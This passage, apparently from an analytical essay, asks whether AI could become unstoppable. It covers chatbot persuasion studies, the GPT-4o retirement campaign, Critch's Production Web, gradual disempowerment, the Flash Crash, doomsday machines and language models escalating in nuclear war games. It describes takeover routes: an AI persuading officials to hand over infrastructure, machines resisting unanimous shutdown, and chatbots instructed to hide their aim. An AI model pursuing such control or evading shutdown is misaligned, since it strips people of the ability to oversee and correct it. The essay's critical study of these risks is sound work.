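The chatbot experiments probably overstate what a campaign could achieve with the same models. The researchers paid people to take part, and most people are unlikely to discuss policy at length with a chatbot outside a survey. Hackenburg and colleagues note that the number of people who see a message varies far more than how much it persuades each of them, so reaching an audience may matter more than having the best arguments. Rival campaigns can also use AI, which might cancel out part of the effect.

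Limited attention is less of an obstacle for the companies that run popular chatbots and feeds, because they already have an audience. Hundreds of millions of people talk to general-purpose chatbots every week, and a company could influence them by changing which positions its chatbot promotes. Hackenburg and colleagues warn that suppliers of persuasive AI could gain power in this way, even if every campaign had equal access to the technology.

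Showing people a chatbot's instructions can make it less persuasive, but the more obvious defence of labelling it as AI does not. In *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (Rauchfleisch and Jungherr, 2026), 1,500 UK adults talked to a chatbot that argued for a policy. Without any warning, it moved opinion by 12.6 points. A prominent label identifying it as AI made no difference (13.1 points), probably because nearly everyone already knew. When participants also saw the chatbot's instructions, which included the position it would argue for and told it to hide its aim, the effect fell to 6.3 points.

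Such a warning depends on an honest operator or a regulator who can check, and people may stop noticing it. Even with the warning, half of the effect remained. These results are closer to the gradual change that Kokotajlo expected than to a collapse of public reasoning. None of the experiments tested whether the world is moving towards fewer and stronger ideologies.

### The campaign to keep GPT-4o

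People can become attached to a chatbot and oppose its withdrawal even if it never prompts them to. When OpenAI launched GPT-5 in August 2025, it removed the older model GPT-4o from ChatGPT for most users. Within hours, thousands of people posted protests, and within days OpenAI restored GPT-4o for paying users. Lai (2026), in *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human*, studied 1,482 English-language posts from 381 accounts on X. About 27% expressed an emotional attachment to the model, for example as a companion, and 13% described relying on it for work or other practical tasks.

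The reprieve lasted about six months. OpenAI (2026) explained that some subscribers had needed more time to move their work to another model and had preferred GPT-4o's warmth. It retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February 2026, by which time only 0.1% of users still chose it each day.

Some users prepared for the loss of GPT-4o by building their own versions, as Quiroz-Gutierrez reported in *Panicked about losing GPT-4o, some ChatGPT users are building DIY versions* (2026). For *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (2026), Wu collected 61,846 posts between August 2025 and March 2026 from the campaign to save the model. The campaign was still active in October 2026, the Chinese technology outlet 量子位 reported in *下架8个月，GPT-4o的拯救行动居然还在继续* (2026). By then, one supporter was asking OpenAI to publish the model's weights so that people could keep it without the company having to run it.

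*The GPT-4o Shock* (2025) raises the possibility that users' attachment to AI systems could keep them in service for longer than is technically optimal. Attachment to GPT-4o delayed its withdrawal but did not prevent it. OpenAI could have turned the model off at any time, and the obstacle was its customers' displeasure. If the company had published the weights, it could not have recalled copies from other people's computers. A popular but dangerous model could therefore become much harder to withdraw if its users persuaded the developer to publish its weights.

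### When everyone agrees to switch the tools off

None of these tools meets the unstoppability criterion. The companies that run feeds and chatbots could shut them down. Small persuasive models on private laptops would be harder to find, but if everyone agreed to stop using them, the owners would delete their copies.

The unanimity condition is especially awkward for persuasion that works by keeping people divided. Suppose a feed made half the population so distrustful of the other half that they could never agree on anything, including whether to turn the feed off. The feed might run forever in practice, but under the definition it would be a coordination failure, however severe, rather than prepotence, because people could stop it if they all agreed, even though the feed prevents that agreement.

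As long as people can still turn persuasion tools off, they can try to rebuild the agreement they need through disclosure rules, better content rankings or ordinary politics. But if a divided society argues for years about whether to restrain some other AI technology, that technology may become prepotent in the meantime, even though the persuasion tools never do.

Lasting changes in values raise a similar difficulty. People whose values have changed may see no reason to change them back, and the experiment on X suggests that some influence persists after the tool is removed. But as long as switching off the tool would stop further changes, the tool is not prepotent, even if nobody could restore the old values.

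### Handing over what people cannot take back

Critch and Krueger's route through social acumen avoids this problem, because it ends with people losing the means to act. As a historical comparison, they cite the Holocaust, which one person's highly influential speech did much to bring about at a time of geopolitical unrest. The comparison shows that persuasion can lead to destruction on an enormous scale, but it is weaker evidence that such a process would be unstoppable, since the countries that defeated Nazi Germany still controlled their own armies and industry.

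An AI system that gained control through persuasion would become prepotent only when people lost the means to take that control back, which might be long after they agreed to give it up. Suppose a system convinces governments to let it manage their power grids, ports and weapons. At first, officials could take back control by changing their minds. But over the years they dismiss the engineers who know how to run the grid without the system, and replace human guards with machines it controls. Eventually everyone might agree that the arrangement was a mistake but be unable to end it.

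A system that could only persuade would not be prepotent. As long as it depended on human soldiers, technicians and officials, the unanimity condition would include them, and its power would end if they all stopped cooperating. To become prepotent, it would also need machines that could hold and run what people had handed over, although other AI systems might supply these. The main exception is persuasion that leads people to do something irreversible, such as fighting a nuclear war. No later agreement could undo the destruction, although people could have refused to fight at any time before launch.

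The experiments provide little evidence about how likely governments are to hand over control. Agreeing with a policy statement, signing a petition or giving away part of a £1 bonus is a far smaller step than surrendering a power grid. But a system might need to convince only a few hundred officials rather than the public. Those officials could be talking to it every day at work, so the difficulty of getting a mass audience's attention would not protect them. They would also have advisers, rivals and laws to restrain them, but no one has tested how well these safeguards would hold up against a system that can keep persuading without tiring. Governments and companies might also hand over control without being persuaded, because the machines do the work more cheaply.

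## An economy run by automated companies

Competition could lead companies to hand control to machines even if no machine persuades them to. *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (Critch, 2021) illustrates this with a fictional future called the Production Web. Humanity dies out at the end of the story, although no single person, company or AI system is the cause.

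### The Production Web

The story begins when researchers publish an algorithm that combines language processing with planning. Rival technology firms use it to build management software, which analyses a company's cash flow, work processes and staff relationships and recommends more profitable decisions. Managers find that the software can direct their staff without them and even handle some conflicts between employees.

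Companies in nearly every industry adopt the software, and it replaces managers at various levels, sometimes including the chief executive. Companies that automate less fall behind and come under pressure to catch up.

The most automated companies negotiate faster and make more deals. Those in materials, property, construction and utilities start trading with each other and with robotic manufacturers. The manufacturers' robots can build almost anything if they have materials, a site, electricity and a few 3D printers. Eventually this network needs nothing from companies outside it. One member adapts the management software to do engineering, including upgrading itself. Within a few years, software and robots replace all the human workers at most of these companies, and the workers leave with generous severance pay.

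Human oversight weakens as the companies speed up. Banks run by people are too slow, so the companies switch to digital currencies, which leaves auditors without a useful paper trail. Regulators cannot work out how the companies produce so much so cheaply. Even board members are unsure whether their own companies are serving humanity or merely appeasing it. Antitrust lawsuits fail because they depend on showing harm to consumers, who are getting plenty of cheap goods.

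People eventually become certain that the companies are pursuing goals incompatible with human survival. By then the companies' facilities are widespread, well defended and essential to everyone's basic needs, so people cannot stop them. The companies no longer have reason to please humans, and they gradually use up or destroy the farmland, drinking water and oxygen that people need but machines do not.

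The first half of the story describes familiar business behaviour. Critch explains much less about how the facilities become well defended, or why companies that started out serving customers end up destroying the water supply.

### What stays the same when the details change

Critch tells the story in several versions, which differ in who does what and when.

| Version | What starts it | Why oversight fails |
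|---|---|---|
| Management first | Software that replaces managers | Companies leave the human banking system |
| Engineering first | Software that replaces engineers | Companies leave the human banking system |
| Banks adapt | Software that replaces managers | Banks automate too, and countries relax their rules to attract business |
| Flash economy | Programs that bargain in a new digital currency | Change is too fast and too popular for governments to unite against it |

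In the version where banks adapt, governments demand detailed reports from the automated companies. Some countries then loosen their rules, and their economies boom. Stricter countries have to follow or lose influence. Some people ask their governments to shut the companies down, but governments could do so only by fighting a civil war against the companies and everyone who depends on them.

The flash economy takes less than two years to develop. Automated organisations broker deals with almost every major company by day 150, and within a year they are giving away 100,000 houses a day. Early in the second year, three of the organisations begin covering the Earth with factories that build more factories. Each factory takes about six hours to assemble and produces five more a day until its resources run out. Even if each one worked for only a day, one factory would lead to nearly ten million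 (5¹⁰) after ten days. Unlike a computer worm, these factories would use up the planet's materials as they multiplied.

In all four versions, automation increases and human control decreases. Critch calls this a robust agent-agnostic process, meaning one that tends to run its course whichever agents carry out its steps. His example is a group walking to a restaurant. The process is robust because if one person wanders off, the others keep going and the straggler catches up. It is agent-agnostic because different people can lead at different times. Persuading the whole group not to go may even be easier than persuading one person.

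Critch suggests that a robust process probably has a control loop, a feedback mechanism that keeps it on course. In the Production Web, the control loop is competitive pressure. Companies that produce faster win business from slower ones, so if one company keeps its human managers, its rivals take its place. Shutting down one company or correcting one AI system would therefore achieve little. Critch recommends reducing the pressure on all companies at once as well as making individual AI systems safer. He also says some robust agent-agnostic processes are good, such as a market in which regulators compete to find better ways of controlling AI.

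The concept helps explain why removing one participant may not change the outcome. However, the versions are weak evidence that a real economy would behave this way, because Critch wrote them all to reach the same ending. One reader of the post objected that the versions assume companies quickly adopt whatever is most efficient. Large companies can remain inefficient for years, and customers may turn against automation.

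### A machine economy that nobody deployed

Critch and Krueger outlined a similar possibility in 2020. Idealistic founders might set up autonomous companies to make finance or manufacturing more efficient, and these companies might later move into mining, oil drilling and forestry. If they could sustain and expand an economy entirely without people, humanity would have nothing to offer them in trade and could no longer influence them that way. Critch and Krueger thought such an economy could be prepotent as a whole.

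Each founder would have launched one company and each customer would have bought something useful, but nobody would have decided to deploy the machine economy as a whole. Critch and Krueger worried that nobody would therefore be responsible for making it safe. Inspecting the companies one at a time might not help, because each could be harmless as long as the others still depended on people.

The Production Web adds a reason companies might keep automating until they reached this point. In its story, people carry out much of the process themselves. Managers buy the software, investors reward the companies that use it, and governments relax the rules. Machines don't become mainly responsible for what happens until late in the story.

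### If every company's AI served its owners

Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, challenged the story in the comments on Critch's post. He agreed that competition would push companies to automate, produce a great deal and reinvest most of what they earned, but argued that this does not determine who benefits in the end. If each company's AI served its shareholders, the shareholders could spend their profits on whatever they valued, including clean water. An AI chief executive that served its board would warn the directors about a coming disaster, and machines that could build factories could also secure food and oxygen. Christiano therefore thought the harm in the story must come from AI systems that fail to do what their owners want.

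Critch replied by describing how a board might lose control of an obedient system. At first the AI chief executive meets the directors regularly, and their comments keep its decisions close to what they want. The meetings slow the company down, so the directors tell the AI to act without consulting them. It warns them that its decisions will suit them less well, but they tell it to go ahead. Every board would prefer all companies to slow down together, but none wants to slow down alone. Critch thinks the AI is still highly aligned with its board, and that the underlying problem is the boards' failure to agree with each other.

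Christiano answered that an AI is misaligned if it keeps its owners satisfied from day to day while drifting further from what they really want. He called this a central example of what alignment research is meant to prevent.

Christiano and Critch disagreed partly about what "aligned" means. Christiano used it for a system that meets some reasonable standard, whereas Critch thought of alignment as a matter of degree. Critch pointed out that 0.9999 is very close to 1, but multiplied by itself a million times it is about 10⁻⁴⁴. Similarly, a flaw too small to notice in one decision might become disastrous after a million. The comparison works only if the errors build on each other and nobody corrects them. Directors who checked the results once a year could correct much of the accumulated error, unless even yearly checks put their company at a serious disadvantage.

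They also disagreed about the size of that disadvantage. Christiano thought that looking after people would cost very little compared with the output of an automated economy. He gave the example of an owner who reinvests 95% of their returns while the average is 99%. If wealth grows in proportion to the share reinvested, the owner's share of the world's wealth changes by a factor of

*G*^(*s*/*S* − 1),

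where *G* is the growth of the whole economy, *s* is the owner's reinvestment rate and *S* is the average rate. By the time the economy has grown 10,000-fold, the factor is about 0.69. The owner has lost nearly a third of their share (Christiano's rough figure was a half) but is still thousands of times richer.

Critch thought the advantage of ignoring human values would be greater early on, when rivals are still racing to automate. He imagined two competing societies that both want to preserve human values. A subculture in one puts efficiency first and makes that society more productive, so the other society copies it to keep up. Christiano asked why people who care only about power would outcompete people who care about human welfare but also invest. Critch suggested that the production-minded parts of both societies might cooperate more easily because their goals are simpler. For example,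 two automated monopolies might agree to charge each other less. But companies that served human owners could make the same deal, so the example does not explain why human interests would lose.

Another commenter argued that the leading governments would step in, because they have regulated companies and invaded countries for much weaker reasons than imminent extinction and are few enough to bargain with one another. Critch was less optimistic. He saw a 10% or greater chance that, this century, two or more cultures would race to give up control over their technology until humanity died out, compared with at most about 3% for a takeover by a single power. He gave these figures in 2021 as personal judgements, without a model.

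Critch agreed with another reader that the story would stop being very plausible if people greatly reduced either the alignment failure or the coordination failure. The remaining dispute is about which failure is harder to fix and how much human control competition would erode. Christiano's objection weakens the story's ending more than its middle. Boards could plausibly give up close supervision to keep pace with rivals, but it is much harder to see why AI systems that still served their owners would let those owners run out of air.

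### Why institutions serve people

In *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Kulveit, Douglas, Krueger and colleagues extend the argument beyond companies to culture and government. They argue that people could permanently lose influence over civilisation through a series of small improvements in AI, without any sudden leap in ability or any AI system plotting to take over.

They begin by observing that economies and governments serve people reasonably well, and give two reasons. People deliberately steer these institutions by voting, striking and choosing what to buy. The institutions also need human work and thought to function. This second reason is easy to overlook because it has been true of every society so far.

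People can buy what they want mainly because others pay them to work. About 60% of US economic output goes to pay for labour, a share that has stayed fairly steady for over a century, and consumer spending accounts for around 70% of output. If machines did the work more cheaply, most people would lose their main source of income, and companies would have less reason to make what those people want. In a simplified model in the paper, wages rise at first and then collapse before automation is complete, so rising pay in the early years would not show that workers were safe.

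Companies would have strong reasons to replace workers with software. They can copy it in moments, run it day and night, and pay no minimum wage or social security contributions for it. Kulveit and colleagues also expect people to stop training for jobs that machines may soon do, which would make human workers less competitive even before the machines were ready.

Harmful ideas have always needed living people to spread them, so an ideology that destroyed its followers tended to disappear with them. This limit would weaken if AI systems could create, select and pass on ideas among themselves. The persuasion experiments do not test this claim, because they measured how single conversations affect people.

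Governments need taxpayers, officials and soldiers. Even a dictator has to worry that the police may refuse an order or join an uprising, but automated security forces might do neither. Kulveit and colleagues point to states funded mainly by oil, which tend to depend less on their citizens and respond to them less. This is some of their best evidence, but it does not show the effect is inevitable. Norway earns a great deal from oil and has remained a democracy, so established institutions can matter more than where the money comes from.

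Each of these losses could make the others worse. Suppose a government taxes AI companies and pays everyone an income. This solves the immediate problem, but citizens now depend on the government for food and rent, and it no longer needs revenue from them. Kulveit and colleagues describe this as shifting the burden, because the arrangement now relies on the government staying responsive to citizens. Meanwhile, the companies would have more money for lobbying and shaping public opinion.

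The paper distinguishes two outcomes. In relative disempowerment, people stay prosperous but control an ever smaller share of the economy. In absolute disempowerment, machines outbid people for land, energy and raw materials until people struggle to meet basic needs.

Neither outcome is necessarily prepotent. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* says that disempowerment is permanent only if people lose their influence and never again have a realistic means of restoring it. Depending on machines does not by itself meet this condition, since people often delegate decisions while keeping the power to change the rules. The unanimity condition is stricter still, because it assumes that everyone agrees, even if that is unrealistic. A machine economy could therefore disempower people permanently without being prepotent.

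### Owners, voters and the state

Christiano's question applies to gradual disempowerment too. People who own AI companies, or who have AI systems investing for them, might stay in control without doing any work. David Duvenaud, one of the paper's authors, answered that the English aristocracy owned the land and had the political connections before the Industrial Revolution, yet mostly missed out on the new wealth. Kings similarly went from absolute rulers to figureheads.

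The comparison shows that owning the old sources of wealth does not guarantee a share of the new ones. But English kings lost their power through open conflict. Parliament's side executed Charles I after a civil war, and a revolution removed James II. Modern owners could also hire AI advisers as capable as anyone else's, whereas an aristocrat could not easily acquire an industrialist's skills.

Another weakness of ownership is that it depends on a state to enforce property rights. Workers who lose their savings can earn more, but people whose labour is worth nothing could not. They would need the state to protect them permanently, just as it was losing its reasons to do so.

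*How to Count AIs* (2026), which proposes a corporate form for AI agents, relies more on politics. It argues that governments could redistribute the wealth, especially to people who lose their jobs to automation, and that humans would keep the power to vote and to regulate AI. Kulveit (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment, Shell Games and Flinches*, had already criticised this kind of answer. People tell him that the state will fix the economy, then that culture will fix the state, and then that the economy or the government will fix culture. Each answer is reasonable by itself, but all these institutions would be losing their need for people at the same time.

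Kulveit also asks whom a powerful AI would serve. Its maker would probably be a large company or a government, so even a perfectly obedient system might obey that institution and not ordinary people. This weakens Christiano's objection for the public, though less so for the people who run those institutions.

*Preconditions of Gradual Disempowerment* questions the assumption that institutions are well enough aligned today for people to correct them when they go wrong. The argument for gradual disempowerment relies on this assumption, so if it is false, the analysis and the policies built on it need to be reconsidered. The danger would be no smaller, because institutions that already ignore people would need to change less to disempower them completely.

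### Would people let it happen?

In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) argues that gradual scenarios leave out how societies react. In the scenarios by Kasirzadeh and by Kulveit and colleagues, feedback only makes the danger worse, and people slide towards disaster without much opposition. Jedlička considers this unlikely, because disruptive technologies have repeatedly provoked organised resistance. English textile workers smashed power looms in 1811 and 1812, and farm labourers destroyed threshing machines in the 1830s. In 2023, Hollywood writers went on strike and demanded rules on the use of AI.

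Future resistance might be more effective, since many of the workers at risk are skilled professionals who may find it easier to organise. Countries would probably also follow different paths, because the European Union has stronger job protections than the United States and the Chinese government has tighter control over its companies. Jedlička therefore expects many branching futures instead of one steady global decline. The mere expectation of very powerful AI might cause enough upheaval to redirect its development, an event Jedlička calls a "social singularity".

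The critique identifies a real gap in *Gradual Disempowerment* but overstates how one-sided the paper is. Kulveit and colleagues ask whether the economy, culture and the state could keep one another in check, and explain why these checks might fail. They also consider popular revolt, but only briefly, and suggest that automated surveillance and policing could prevent it. They do not appear to have answered Jedlička directly.

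The historical evidence for Jedlička's view is also inconclusive. The machine-breakers slowed mechanisation only briefly, as Jedlička acknowledges, and a failed revolt can strengthen the existing order. Jedlička also expects workers and suppliers who depend on AI companies for income to defend those companies as a bloc, much like the people in the Production Web whose dependence makes a shutdown impossible. The critique gives good reason to doubt a smooth decline, but Jedlička accepts that disempowerment could still happen, perhaps after a long period of little resistance.

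Strikes and boycotts work only while companies need workers and customers. If serious resistance began only after companies could do without both, people would have lost their most peaceful ways of forcing a change.

### How far companies run without people

Entrepreneurs are trying to automate whole companies, but the examples so far are small. *This Startup Wants to Buy a Company* (Gil, 2026) reports that the startup Skyfall AI plans to spend up to $1 million to buy a software or online retail business. Its AI would take over pricing, marketing, customer support, finance and operations, with less and less human involvement. The founders first tested the system on RollerCoaster Tycoon, a video game about running a theme park. Skyfall had not yet bought a company when Gil reported the plan in July 2026, so the plan reflects investors' hopes and doesn't show that the technology can run a business.

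People who use AI agents in their own businesses say human review is a bottleneck. In *Zero-Human Companies Still Need Humans* (2026), an episode of DevOps Paradox, a podcast for software professionals, Viktor Farcic says he can review about five pieces of AI work in a night, so reviewing a hundred a day would take nineteen more people like him. His co-host adds that someone has to step in when an AI marketing chief makes things up.

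This is one person's experience, and better AI could need much less checking. Critch's story also suggests that competition could remove the bottleneck while human review was still useful. If rivals stopped checking most of the work and did well anyway, a company that still reviewed everything would look slow and expensive.

Kulveit and colleagues propose tracking the change across the whole economy by measuring the share of output that comes from AI, the fraction of major corporate decisions that AI systems make, and the amount of money those systems spend without supervision. These figures would be far more informative than one company's announcement. Statisticians would also need to measure physical independence, because a business can run its office without staff while relying on people to deliver its goods and maintain its power supply.

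### From early automation to self-sufficiency

Whether people could stop an automated economy depends on what it still needs from them, and on what they need from it.

| Stage | What the companies need from people | What stopping them would involve | Unstoppable under the strict definition? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | Workers, suppliers and customers | Switching off the software and putting people back in charge | No |
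| Dependent | Some essential parts, repairs or materials | Losing goods and services that people need to live, or replacing them first | No |
| Self-sustaining | Nothing | Disabling machines that can maintain, replace and perhaps defend themselves | Possibly |

Companies today are at the early stage. If everyone agreed to stop, owners could turn off the management software and employees could take over again. Prices might rise and some companies might fail, but people would still have the skills and equipment to do the work. Competition could make such an agreement very hard to reach, which would be a coordination failure.

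At the dependent stage, a sudden shutdown could kill many people. Suppose food stocks would last three months, but it would take two years to train farmers and drivers and build equipment that people could operate. A united humanity would do better to prepare for two years before switching the machines off. This would work only if the companies left people enough land, materials and time. Preparing would become harder as fewer people remembered how to do the work, so delay would be dangerous even while a shutdown remained possible.

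The version of the Production Web in which banks adapt seems to reach this stage. But governments could shut the companies down without a civil war if the companies' human supporters also agreed to it, so this economy is not yet prepotent.

Critch and Krueger's argument therefore depends on the self-sustaining stage, because self-sufficiency alone is not enough. People could still bomb a power station that repaired itself but had no defenses. They might not even need to, because the unanimity condition also includes every shareholder, director and engineer. If the machines still obeyed these people, a single order from each company's owners would end the machine economy.

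To be unstoppable, the machines would have to keep running against the wishes of everyone who had ever been in charge of them, and withstand attempts to destroy them. This brings back Christiano's objection in a stronger form. Competition between companies may explain why people give up control, but coordination problems alone would not make the machines keep running after a unanimous order to stop. Some further failure would have to occur, though it need not involve machines that want power. For example, security software might treat a shutdown order as an attack, or the companies might have replaced their systems so many times that no human could reach the controls.

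In the flash economy, the automated organisations fortify their factories against one another in case of a future war, so the defences that keep people out are partly a result of competition. In the slower versions, Critch states that the facilities are well defended without explaining why.

### The physical work

A self-sustaining economy would have to automate much more than office work. Machines would need to mine and refine ores, generate electricity, make computer chips and motors, transport materials and goods, and build and repair the machines that do all this. As with self-copying software, the number of machines would grow only if new ones were built faster than old ones wore out. If a typical machine lasts ten years, every ten machines would together have to produce more than one new machine a year.

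The machine economy has to produce every essential input itself. If people were the only source of one chemical needed to make chips, they could withhold it, and chip production would stop once the stockpile ran out. An economy that was 99% automated could still be easy to stop if the remaining 1% included something essential. A company run by software, such as the one Skyfall hopes to create, would be a step towards automated management but would show almost nothing about whether mining or chip-making could be automated.

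If machines did reach this point, they would meet the impact criterion more easily than worms or persuasion tools would. Humanity transformed the Earth largely through farming, mining, building and burning fuel, and a machine economy would do many of the same things. It would still have to expand, since a few self-maintaining factories in a desert would not rival the impact of the agricultural and industrial revolutions. Competition between the companies could drive that expansion, as it does in Critch's story.

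No single agent would have to run such an economy, because each company could pursue its own contracts without a common plan. General intelligence is harder to rule out. A mining robot and a program that negotiates steel prices can both be narrow, but an economy that had replaced every human worker would collectively have most of the abilities that people use at work, which would make it a case of patchwork AGI. It would also have to solve new problems without human help, such as a mine running out of ore or a part that no supplier still makes.

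## Trading algorithms and automated retaliation

An automated economy would take years to become self-sufficient, so people would have time to notice, but some machines act too quickly for that. On 6 May 2010, trading programs drove US share prices down by 5 to 6% within minutes, and people found out why only afterwards. Cold War strategists even considered building a nuclear deterrent that nobody could call off.

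### The crash of 6 May 2010

The trouble began in Chicago, in the market for E-mini futures, contracts whose value follows the S&P 500 index of large US companies. The two federal market regulators reconstructed the sequence in a joint report. Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues (2017) quote the report at length in *The Flash Crash* and check it against records of every E-mini trade. CME Group, which runs the market, described the final half-second in a document published by the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC).

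| Eastern time | What happened |
|---|---|
| 2:32 pm | A fund company's program starts selling 75,000 E-mini contracts, worth about $4.1 billion |
| 2:32–2:45 | The program sells about 35,000 of them while prices fall, slowly at first |
| 2:45:28 | Buy orders shrink to less than 1% of their level that morning. The price drops 12.75 points (about 1.2%) in half a second, and the exchange's software pauses trading |
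| 2:45:33 | Trading resumes and E-mini prices steady, then recover |
| 2:40–3:00 | In more than 300 individual shares and funds, over 20,000 trades go through at prices at least 60% away from their 2:40 level |
| 3:08 | E-mini prices are nearly back to where they were before the drop |

Nautilus' *Why the Flash Crash Really Matters* names the seller as Waddell & Reed, an old fund company in Kansas, and calls the order basically unremarkable, but it was the largest one-day change in any trader's E-mini position that year. The program's only rule was to sell at 9% of the volume traded in the previous minute, whatever the price. Some months before, the same company had taken more than five hours to sell a similar quantity, using human traders as well as programs that took account of price. This time the program finished in about twenty minutes.

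The rule makes sense if heavy trading means that many people want to buy. That afternoon, much of the volume came from high-frequency traders, firms whose programs buy and sell many times a second and rarely hold much for long. They bought from the fund's program and quickly sold to one another. The regulators found that in one 14-second stretch, these firms traded more than 27,000 contracts but ended up holding only about 200 more. If such reselling doubles the volume from 10,000 contracts a minute to 20,000, the fund's program raises its target from 900 contracts to 1,800, even though no new buyers have arrived.

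Falling prices also set off stop orders, which are standing instructions to sell if the price drops to a certain level. Each sale pushes the price down further and can set off the next. Stop orders for about 400 contracts caused the last 6 points of the fall in five milliseconds. Meanwhile, other programs were buying the cheap futures and selling the matching shares in New York, which spread the fall to the stock market.

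Kirilenko and colleagues studied the 16 busiest high-frequency accounts. Together these never held more than about 4,000 contracts, so they could not have absorbed a sale of 75,000. Their trading followed price movements in the same way as on the previous three days. As part of this usual pattern, they sold about 2,000 contracts just before the pause, when hardly anyone was buying.

Researchers still disagree about how much the fund's program contributed to the crash. Menkveld and Yueshen (2019), in *The Flash Crash: A Cautionary Tale About Highly Fragmented Markets*, argue that the trading that normally links the futures and stock markets broke down, leaving the seller dependent on buyers in Chicago. The data company Nanex says the program never sold at whatever price buyers were offering, but Menkveld and Yueshen found that half of its orders did.

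Nobody seems to have intended the crash. A British trader, Navinder Sarao, later pleaded guilty to fraud and to "spoofing", or placing orders while intending to cancel them. US authorities said his orders on 6 May added to the selling pressure. But he was trying to profit from small price movements, and the crash would not have happened without other traders' programs.

### Five seconds without trading

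The exchange's software halts trading when a chain of stop orders would move the price too far, which for the E-mini meant more than 6 points. Traders can place, change or cancel orders during the pause, but no trades go through until the market reopens with an auction. CME Group (2010) credits the five-second pause with giving buyers time to return. The company had an interest in saying so, but the timing supports its claim.

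The pause worked less well for individual shares. E-mini futures all trade on one platform, so one rule could halt them, but US shares trade on many exchanges. Some shares kept falling after the futures had recovered, and a few sold for a cent. The exchanges later cancelled trades that were 60% or more away from pre-crash prices. An existing rule for halting the whole stock market did not apply because the overall fall was too small.

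Regulators then extended pauses to individual shares. From June 2010, as the SEC explained in a bulletin for investors, trading in an S&P 500 share stopped for five minutes if its price moved by 10% or more within five minutes. A year later the rule covered all listed shares. However, a single mistaken trade could set off a pause, as Cooley's *SEC Approves Two Pilot Programs to Address Market Volatility* describes. In May 2012 the SEC approved a replacement called "limit up-limit down", which blocks trades outside a moving price band and pauses trading only if the price stays at the edge of the band for more than 15 seconds. On the same day it approved new rules for halting the whole market (Nazareth, 2012, *“Limit Up-Limit Down” Plan and Circuit Breakers Approved*).

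The whole-market rules halted trading four times in March 2020, as the pandemic spread, and trading resumed each time. The pauses for individual shares have had side effects. On 24 August 2015, nearly 1,300 of these pauses made it hard to value funds that held the paused shares. Small crashes have continued. *HFTs and Flash Events: Trading Activity and Liquidity Dynamics around MFCs* cites a study that found 65 in 37 large French shares during 2013.

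### Wiener's warning

Wiener warned in 1960 that machines could act too fast for people to stop them, even if people understood the machines. He gave the example of a driver who sees the danger but brakes too late to avoid the wall. The last five milliseconds of the fall in E-mini prices fit this description, since a blink takes at least twenty times as long.

But Wiener was worried about actions that were irrevocable as well as fast. Most of the losses on 6 May reversed within half an hour, and the exchanges undid many of the worst trades. People had also written the rule for the pause in advance, which let them intervene at machine speed. This kind of control works only if somebody has foreseen roughly what might go wrong and the machines have to pass through a point where the rule can stop them.

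The crash therefore meets neither criterion for prepotence. Every firm could have switched off its programs, and the exchanges could have closed. The half-hour of market disruption also fell far short of the impact criterion. The crash is still a clear example of simple programs, with different owners and no common goal, together producing an outcome that none of them was built to produce. Competition rewards traders for speed, so no firm would have wanted to slow down alone.

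A missile in flight doesn't pass through an exchange, and nobody can cancel an explosion the next day.

### Kahn's doomsday machine

Herman Kahn, a strategist at RAND, imagined the extreme case of automated retaliation in *On Thermonuclear War* (1960). A device that could destroy all human life would be buried thousands of feet underground and connected to a computer. Sensors across the United States would send data to the computer, and if it detected, say, five nuclear explosions in the country, it would set off the device.

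Kahn used the doomsday machine to test the theory that a deterrent should be as frightening and automatic as possible, and did not want anyone to build it. By that standard the machine is close to ideal, because an enemy could not hope that the American president would lose his nerve. But Kahn thought a good deterrent should also be controllable and unlikely to go off by accident. He reported that nearly everyone he asked rejected the machine, except some scientists and engineers who cared only about deterrence.

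The computer needs almost no intelligence, since it only has to recognise explosions and count to five. Its designers deliberately make the machine unstoppable, because an enemy might gamble on their calling it off if they could. In *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), Kenneth Payne, who studies strategy at King's College London, mentions recent experimental support for the idea that automated nuclear threats may be more credible because they reduce human control.

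The drawback is that the device stays dangerous for as long as it exists. If the chance of a false alarm setting it off is *p* each year, and the years are independent, the chance of at least one disaster in *n* years is

1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*.

If *p*, the annual probability of failure, is 0.1%, the risk over fifty years is about 5%. If *p* is 1%, the risk is about 39%. A government would have to believe that the machine reduced the risk of war by more than this, and it would have no good way of measuring *p*, because there would be no earlier failures from which to estimate it.

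### Perimeter and the officers in the bunker

Perimeter, a Soviet system that went into service in 1985, is the nearest thing to a real doomsday machine. The Soviet leadership feared that an American first strike might kill everyone with the authority to order retaliation. Most of what outsiders know about Perimeter comes from Valery Yarynich, a former officer of the Soviet rocket forces who worked on nuclear command systems, and from *The Dead Hand* (2009), a history by the journalist David Hoffman.

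In their account, the leaders would switch Perimeter on during a crisis. It would then monitor for the light, radiation and ground shocks of nuclear explosions, and check whether the General Staff could still communicate. If it detected explosions and the General Staff could not communicate, authority to launch would pass to a few duty officers in a deep bunker. They could fire rockets that would transmit launch orders to the surviving nuclear missiles while flying over the country.

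The designers considered leaving out the officers, but the Soviets rejected the fully automatic version, according to Yarynich and Hoffman. Stories about a computer that can start a nuclear war by itself therefore go beyond the evidence. In 2011 the commander of Russia's rocket forces said Perimeter still existed and was on duty. How much of it is automatic today is not public.

Yarynich believed that Perimeter made war less likely. A leader who received an uncertain warning of attack could switch the system on and wait, knowing that retaliation would follow if the warning proved true. Otherwise, he would have had minutes to decide whether to launch before the missiles landed. This is a serious argument, but it depends on the sensors and the officers working properly during a nuclear attack.

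Perimeter is also very different from Kahn's machine because its officers could refuse to launch and the leaders could switch the system off. It is harder to judge how much protection the officers provide. A handful of people cut off from the world, with permission already granted and instruments indicating that their country had been destroyed, might feel they had little choice.

### Language models in simulated crises

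Governments now have to decide how much software should advise the people in such bunkers. Payne tested how language models behave in a nuclear crisis by having Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of two rival powers in 21 games, with a total of 329 turns. On each turn, both models assessed the situation, predicted the opponent's move, announced an intention and then chose an action, which did not have to match the announcement. The 30 possible actions ranged from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. Occasionally the simulation replaced a model's choice with a more aggressive one, to represent an accident.

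Each model used tactical nuclear weapons in most of its games, from 64% for GPT-5.2 to 86% for Claude. All-out nuclear war was rare. Gemini chose it once, and the accident rule twice escalated a lesser attack by GPT-5.2 to all-out war. GPT-5.2 had described the strikes in one of those attacks as "strictly limited". No model chose any of the eight options that involved a concession, even when losing badly.

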